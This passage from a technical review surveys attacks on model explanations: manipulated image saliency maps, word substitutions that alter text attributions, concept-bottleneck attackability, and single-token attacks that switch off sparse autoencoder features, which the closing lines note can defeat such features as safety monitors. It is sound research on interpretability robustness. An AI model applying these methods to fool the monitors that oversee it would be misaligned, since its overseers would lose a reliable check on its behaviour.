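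The sparsity of the maps also affects the distance between them. Suppose two maps each spread a total score of 1 evenly over 100 pixels, with no pixel in common. The squared distance between them is 0.02. If each map uses only 10 pixels, the squared distance is 0.2, ten times as large, without any attack. In Chen and colleagues' example images, the maps from flattened training covered the most pixels and those from sharpened training the fewest. They conclude that the higher scores come from a larger starting distance rather than from a flatter landscape.

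Their experiment shows that robust accuracy alone doesn't determine how a model's maps behave. The two may still be correlated in practice, because a special penalty can separate properties that normally occur together. Ordinary adversarial training could still make most maps harder to forge, as Hahnemann and colleagues found for GradCAM. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to compute both scores on the same networks and explanation methods, and divide the final distance by the starting one.

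### Stable under noise, less stable by output

Adversarial training may also improve one kind of stability while worsening another. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, from March 2026, compares ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, both with and without an added smoothing step. It measures input-side stability as the SSIM between maps before and after adding Gaussian noise that doesn't change the prediction. It measures output-side stability with Agarwal and colleagues' relative output stability, the ratio of a map's relative change to the change in the logits. Lower values of this ratio are better.

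The smoothing step is a small addition after the network's first block. It blurs each feature grid with a 3 by 3 Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred grids and adds the result to the originals. The paper's reasoning is the curvature argument again, since sharp fluctuations in early features can make the gradient change abruptly. For the plain gradient, the results were:

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial, smoothed |
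|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Sparsity | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | Relative output stability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Relative output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Relative output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Sparsity here is the Gini index, which is 0 when every pixel has the same score and close to 1 when only one pixel has a nonzero score. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Adversarial training improved input-side stability on all three datasets, and smoothing improved it further. Adversarial training made output-side stability worse, and smoothing reversed part of that decline, but only by 0.01 on CIFAR-10.

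The trade-off may come partly from the formula. Adversarial training makes the logits respond less to small input changes, which shrinks the denominator. If the relative change in a map falls from 4 to 2 while the change in the logits falls from 2 to 0.5, the ratio doubles from 2 to 4 even though the map is steadier. Sparse maps also contain more scores near zero, and this measure exaggerates changes in those scores. Reporting the numerator and denominator separately would show how much of the trade-off is real.

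Other filters gave mixed results. On ImageNette, a mean filter lowered the plain gradient's value to 2.52, better than the ordinary network's. On Fashion-MNIST, a median filter raised the value for Integrated Gradients from 9.19 to 11.94. Smoothing the features doesn't always help, and the best filter depends on the data and the explanation method. Accuracy can also drop sharply. On ImageNette, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 96.3% to 70.8%, and smoothing lowered it further to 66.6%.

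### What 65 people thought of the maps

In the same paper, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated plain-gradient maps from the three kinds of network. Each student saw 60 maps in random order, without knowing which network had produced them. They scored each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and on whether it made them trust the classification.

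| Network | Sufficient information | Trust | Chosen as most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial, smoothed | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

Adversarial training made the largest difference, raising the ratings for information and trust by about a point each. Smoothing added 0.34 to the information rating but only 0.06 to the trust rating. Even the best maps scored just above the midpoint of the scale.

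The participants judged how the maps looked and didn't compare them before and after an attack, so their ratings are not evidence of stability. Nor does a preference for cleaner maps show that those maps describe the model better; only removal tests can show that. On CIFAR-10, the paper's removal score for Integrated Gradients rose from 0.42 to 0.49 with adversarial training and stayed at 0.49 with smoothing. On Fashion-MNIST, it fell from 0.32 to 0.31 with adversarial training and to 0.28 with smoothing.

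### Stability without adversarial training

Methods other than adversarial training can also make gradient maps more stable. In May 2026, *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* compared adversarial training with five other methods on ImageNette. An attacker changed each image to turn its gradient map as far as possible from the original direction, with a small penalty for changing the model's output. Apart from that penalty, the score is $2\sin(\alpha/2)$, where α is the angle between the original and changed maps. The score ranges from 0 for no change in direction to 2 for a complete reversal, and it ignores changes in the map's overall brightness.

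| Training method | ResNet50 accuracy | ResNet50 map change | ViT accuracy | ViT map change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Smooth activations from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
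| Smooth activations after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

ViT is a transformer that classifies images. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights where the loss stays low even if they change slightly. On ResNet50, adversarial training reduced the typical turn in the explanation map from about 36° to 12°, but three methods that kept the network accurate reduced it to about 6°.

Training with a high learning rate, which moves the weights further at each step, gave nearly the best accuracy and stability without extra computation, while the gradient penalty made training about four times slower. The paper argues that training with large steps can't settle in regions where the loss curves sharply. It also proves, under idealised conditions, that regions where the loss is flatter with respect to the weights have lower curvature with respect to the input.

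The last row shows that a perfectly stable map can be worthless. Replacing ReLU with a smoother function after training brought the map change to zero, but accuracy was 10%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. With β-smoothing, this failure would not show up in the accuracy, because the original network would still make the predictions.

The comparison probably makes every method look better than it is, because its attack took only ten steps, while Hahnemann and colleagues needed at least 200 for GradCAM with a fixed target. Judging by the paper's formula for compute, the adversarial training in the table also appears to use a single attack step, so PGD training might have done better.

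These gains do not extend reliably to maps built from a transformer's attention weights, which record how much the network draws on each part of the image. In a standard transformer, the weights in each set sum to 1. An attacker can change the weights more when they can concentrate on a few parts than when they have to stay nearly equal. High learning rates encourage concentration, so they could make attention maps less stable even though they steadied gradient maps. Removing the requirement that the weights sum to 1 allowed high learning rates to steady attention maps too, but the benefit depended heavily on which activation function was used instead.

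## Do these tests work for text and for explanations by concepts?

Researchers have run the same kinds of tests on text classifiers and found that substituting a few words can greatly change an explanation without changing the label. These results are harder to interpret than those for images, because replacing even one word can change what a sentence means. Some explanations use named concepts, such as "curved beak", instead of pixels or words. Fewer studies have attacked these, and some of the published figures are unsound.

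### What counts as a small change to a text

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. The model has gradients with respect to these numbers, so the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients can score a token by summing the scores of its embedding's entries. PGD, however, would move an embedding to a point that matches no token, so the result would not be text. An attack on text therefore has to change whole words or characters.

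Gradients can still guide that choice. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the embedding $e_a$ of the current word, the linear approximation behind FGSM also estimates the effect of replacing that word with another word, $b$:

$$L(b) - L(a) \approx g^\top (e_b - e_a) .$$

*HotFlip* (2017) uses derivatives in this way to pick substitutions. The estimate is less reliable than for FGSM because replacing a word often changes the embedding a lot, so an attacker has to run the model on the most promising candidates to see which ones work. Other attacks try many substitutions without using gradients.

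For text, the attack budget is a number of words rather than an ℓ∞ limit. In *SAFER* (2020), the attacker may replace at most $R$ words, each with an entry from a fixed list of synonyms. Five words with 15 synonyms each give over a million versions of a sentence, so most attacks change one word at a time and keep the best result. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) allows only one substitution and requires the new sentence to be fluent and similar in meaning to the original.

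Researchers usually check that a changed sentence keeps its meaning by using a second network to turn the original and changed sentences into vectors, then comparing the vectors by cosine similarity. Strict conditions on the changes can rule out most attacks. Under such conditions, *HotFlip* produced only 41 adversarial examples with one or two changed words, from 2% of the movie-review sentences that the model had classified correctly.

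### Same label, different word scores

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, introduced a prediction-preserving attack called TextExplanationFooler. It needs only the model's outputs and explanations:

1. Mask each word in turn, measure how much the attribution map changes, and rank the words by this amount.
2. For the highest-ranked word, collect 15 synonyms and discard any that are a different part of speech.
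3. Discard any synonym that changes the predicted label, and keep the one that moves the map furthest from the original.
4. Repeat with the next word until the attack reaches its limit, which was at most 40% of the words.

The experiments covered six kinds of model, including the transformers BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, on five datasets of news articles and reviews. The explanations came from the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and attention weights. In every combination of these, the attack lowered the correlation between the explanations of the original and altered texts more than random synonyms did. No kind of model was clearly more robust for the two gradient methods, but attention weights were more stable in transformers than in an older network. The semantic similarity between the original and altered sentences mostly stayed above 0.7.

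In one headline, word substitutions reduced the correlation between the Integrated Gradients maps to −0.07, while the model's confidence in the label "World" only fell from 0.99 to 0.97. But one substitution was "clinton" for "rumsfeld". These are different people, so part of the change in the explanation may be appropriate. Another common replacement was "cinematographic" for "movie", which few writers would use.

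The choice of synonym mattered more than the choice of word to replace. Replacing words in random order with the best synonyms worked almost as well as the full attack, while replacing them in the best order with random synonyms did little better than a fully random attack. Substitutions chosen for one model and explanation method also disrupted explanations from other models and methods, though less than a direct attack did.

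*Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the same group, addresses the poor substitutes. It adapts the local Lipschitz estimate to text, dividing the change in the map by the distance between the original and altered sentences. That distance is based on either their semantic similarity or the rise in perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the wording is according to a language model. The new attack uses a language model to fill in masked words, so its substitutes fit the context. In one example, the older attack changed "press the delete key" to "newspaper the delete key" and scored 1.1. The new attack changed it to "hit the delete key", which altered the map more and scored 30.

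But a word that fits is not always a synonym. In a sports headline, the new attack replaced "the streak" with "the steelers", and the similarity score was still 0.97. So automatic checks can't guarantee that a text kept its meaning, and neither paper reports that people judged the altered sentences.

### How much do random synonyms change?

Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, provide the noise control that text studies need. Their attack generates label-preserving substitutions and picks the version whose map is furthest from the original in ℓ2 distance. The control picks a version at random. For Integrated Gradients on 500 movie-review sentences, the average Spearman correlations with the original map were:

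| Words changed | DistilBERT, attack | DistilBERT, random | RoBERTa, attack | RoBERTa, random | Adversarially trained BERT, attack | Adversarially trained BERT, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 20–30% | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 40–50% | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

When 20–30% of the words are changed, random synonyms lower DistilBERT's correlation by 0.41, which is much of the 0.58 drop the attack causes.

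The adversarially trained BERT had the least stable maps of the three models. The table has no ordinary BERT for comparison, so we can't tell whether adversarial training made the maps less stable.

### When the substitution flips the label

*Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* (Chen and Ji, 2022) compares the same model with and without adversarial training, using attacks that aim to change the prediction. One of these attacks, TextFooler, replaces important words with synonyms until the label flips. The paper then compares the Integrated Gradients scores before and after the attack. It computes the scores for each class separately and averages the results, so a change in the explained class can't cause the differences. The top-5 overlap counts a word and its synonym as the same word.

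| Data and model | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Kendall correlation | Top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, BERT | 91.3% | 4.7% | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| with adversarial training | 91.4% | 5.6% | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| with FLAT | 91.5% | 12.4% | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Movie reviews, DeBERTa | 94.2% | 5.2% | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| News, BERT | 93.6% | 11.8% | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| with adversarial training | 90.3% | 30.7% | 0.25 | 0.40 |
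| with FLAT | 94.1% | 32.3% | 0.45 | 0.53 |

The transformers BERT and DeBERTa were about equally easy to fool on the movie reviews, but DeBERTa's word scores changed much less. How often a model's predictions flip is therefore a poor guide to how much its explanations change.

On the news articles, adversarial training nearly tripled BERT's accuracy under attack, but its explanations became less consistent. Hahnemann and colleagues found the opposite for GradCAM. However, they ran a new PGD attack at every training step, whereas Chen and Ji generated adversarial texts in three to five rounds and added them to the training data. The tests also differ, because Hahnemann and colleagues' clearest results came from attacks that did not try to change the prediction.

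FLAT, Chen and Ji's own method, learns one importance score for each word in the vocabulary and penalises differences between a word's score and its substitute's. It improved both accuracy under attack and consistency for BERT and DeBERTa on both datasets. The improvement in consistency is partly expected, because the penalty is designed to produce it.

Chen and Ji did not measure random synonyms or separate the texts whose label flipped from those whose label stayed the same, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the change comes from the flip and how much from the new words. Wu and colleagues compared flipped and unflipped photographs under the same attack, but no one seems to have done this for text.

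Attributions can still help locate replaced words. In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), gradient attribution ranked over 80% of the replaced words among a review's top 20 when an attack had changed one to six words. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) instead used attributions to choose which words to attack. SHAP scores were the best guide, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did about as well as picking words at random.

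### Prompts for large language models

A large language model generates text instead of choosing from a few labels, so a changed prompt can alter the answer in many ways. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) simplifies the problem. It measures each word's importance by removing that word, then records how often the most important word changes after a perturbation. This "flip rate" is easy to understand but sensitive to near-ties. If two words score 0.41 and 0.40, a tiny change can swap their order, and the metric counts that swap as a complete failure.

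*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) added one token to the end of each prompt and compared the sets of essential tokens before and after. The average IoU was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. If the two sets are the same size, an IoU of 0.45 means they share about 62% of their tokens. The test used only ten prompts per model, and all three models are now old, so the results can't support a ranking.

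*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) found more stability when it duplicated, paraphrased or reordered parts of prompts. It also shows why the method with the highest stability score isn't always the best. When a prompt contains the same information twice, some methods split the credit between the copies. Their rankings remain stable, but each copy looks less important than the information is. The paper's method, RISE, avoids most of this splitting but has a slightly lower rank correlation.

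Neither study searched for the worst possible prompt, so an attacker could probably disturb the explanations more than these studies did. There is much less evidence for large language models than for image classifiers, and none of the evidence cited here shows how attributions behave in the strongest models of 2026.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model predicts a class in two stages. A network first gives each of $K$ named concepts a score between 0 and 1, and these scores are the explanation. A second classifier, often linear, then computes the class from the scores alone, so an attacker who changes only the image can't flip the prediction without changing at least one concept score.

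Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, calculates how large that change must be. For a linear second stage, where $w_y$ and $w_t$ are the weights of the current and target classes and $m$ is the margin between them, the smallest change that reaches the boundary is

$$\delta = \frac{m}{\lVert w_t - w_y \rVert_2^2}\,(w_t - w_y), \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert_2 = \frac{m}{\lVert w_t - w_y \rVert_2} .$$

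This is DeepFool's formula for a linear model, applied to concepts instead of pixels. The attackability score is the reciprocal of the smallest of these distances across all target classes, so a higher score means a more fragile prediction.

For example, suppose a model scores a bird 0.8 for "curved beak" and 0.1 for "long tail". The logit for "hawk" is 3 times the beak score, and the logit for "crane" is 4 times the tail score. The logits are 2.4 and 0.4, so the margin is 2. The difference between the weights is (−3, 4), which has length 5, so the distance is 2/5 = 0.4 and the attackability is 1/0.4 = 2.5. The smallest change is (−0.24, 0.32), which moves the concept scores to 0.56 and 0.42 and both logits to 1.68.

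If the model's display rounds concept scores to yes or no at 0.5, it shows a curved beak and no long tail both before and after the attack. A slightly larger change would switch the prediction from hawk to crane while the displayed explanation stayed the same.

A dataset's attackability is the average of these scores, and a few fragile images can dominate it. Two images with distances of 0.4 and 0.01 have scores of 2.5 and 100, so their average is about 51. The median distance would be easier to interpret.

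Sridhar tested a model with 312 concepts on 15 bird species. His defence, SPECTRA, adds a term to the training loss that rewards larger distances. The results for different weights on this term included:

| Weight | Perturbation size | Attackability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 2.196 | 72.2% |
| 0.079 | 1.97 | 0.507 | 70.7% |
| 0.083 | 14.30 | 0.070 | 70.2% |
| 0.1 | 4,249.58 | 0.000 | 61.6% |
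| 1 | 36,764,692 | 0.000 | 46.0% |

Sridhar claims that SPECTRA raises the smallest change from 0.46 to over 4,200 and keeps accuracy within 2.2% of the original, but no single model in the table achieves both. Perturbation size and attackability are reciprocals of each other, so they are a single result.

The largest sizes in the table can't be those of the smallest changes that flip a prediction. Every concept score lies between 0 and 1, so two sets of 312 scores can be at most $\sqrt{312}$, or about 17.7, apart. Replacing all of an image's concept scores with those of an image that the model assigns to another species would flip the prediction. The smallest change therefore can't exceed 17.7 unless the model predicts the same species for every image, and a model with 61.6% accuracy on 15 species almost certainly doesn't. Even 14.30 would be close to the maximum. The table may still reflect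 some gain in robustness, but the size of that gain is unknown.

A real attacker also has to change the image. Sridhar shows that if the concept network never stretches a distance by more than a factor $L$, changing its output by $\delta$ requires changing the image by at least $\lVert \delta \rVert_2 / L$. A defence that doubles the distance between concepts doesn't raise this minimum if it also doubles $L$, and the paper doesn't report $L$.

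*Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) had already introduced attacks that remove or add concepts in concept models, and *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes versions that leave the label unchanged. A linear second stage leaves many ways to change the concepts without changing the label. With 312 concepts and 15 classes, the margins depend on at most 14 directions, so changes along the other 298 or more have no effect on any margin.

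A bottleneck can make predictions more or less robust, depending on where the attack takes place. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) used Auto-PGD on a system that included an image generator. The concept model resisted changes to the generator's latent code better than a standard model did, but it was more vulnerable to changes in concept space.

### Sparse autoencoder features

Most language models have no named concepts, so researchers try to extract some afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds a language model's internal activations from a few active features out of many thousands. It computes

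$$z = \phi(W h + b) ,$$

where $h$ is the activation vector and $\phi$ sets most entries to zero. People then label each feature according to the texts that activate it.

The cutoff can make the set of active features unstable. Suppose an autoencoder keeps only the three highest scores, and the top four are 5.0, 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9. If the third score falls and the fourth rises by just over 0.05 each, the fourth feature replaces the third. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) identifies this kind of cutoff as a reason features can drop out when a text is reworded without changing its meaning.

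Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, attacked features from two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B. Each attack could replace one token or add one at the end. It used gradients on the embeddings to propose hundreds of tokens, ran the model on a batch of candidates, kept the best, and repeated this 10 to 30 times. One token reduced the overlap with the original active features to roughly 20–30%, averaged over all positions in the prompt. In another test, one token nearly doubled the overlap with the active features of an unrelated text.

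Replacing one word with an ordinary synonym also changed the features, though much less, leaving an overlap of 66–73% depending on the model. The replacement never switched off the features selected for having the highest activations, so the features that were lost probably had weaker activations.

Li and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept directly from the language model's activations. The probes looked for broad concepts, such as whether a prompt was harmful or a review was positive. The attacks raised the rate at which the probes missed the concept by at most 4.5 percentage points. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the autoencoder is fragile while the language model's own representation is stable.

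That conclusion holds for the broad concepts they tested. A probe for harmfulness can't show whether the attack changed a finer detail, such as the kind of harm, and some features may have responded correctly to such a change. The attack limits the number of changed tokens but not the change in meaning, and a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Many of the prompts had only 10 to 20 tokens, so one token was a fairly large part of the prompt.

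Features are more stable under ordinary rewording. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) found that the features for an entity overlapped well above chance across different phrasings, and that each feature's activation pattern was over 90% consistent. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that changing a prompt's context or format altered the active features more than small local edits did. A feature can therefore be reliable enough for studying ordinary text but still fail as a safety monitor, because someone may choose a token specifically to switch it off.
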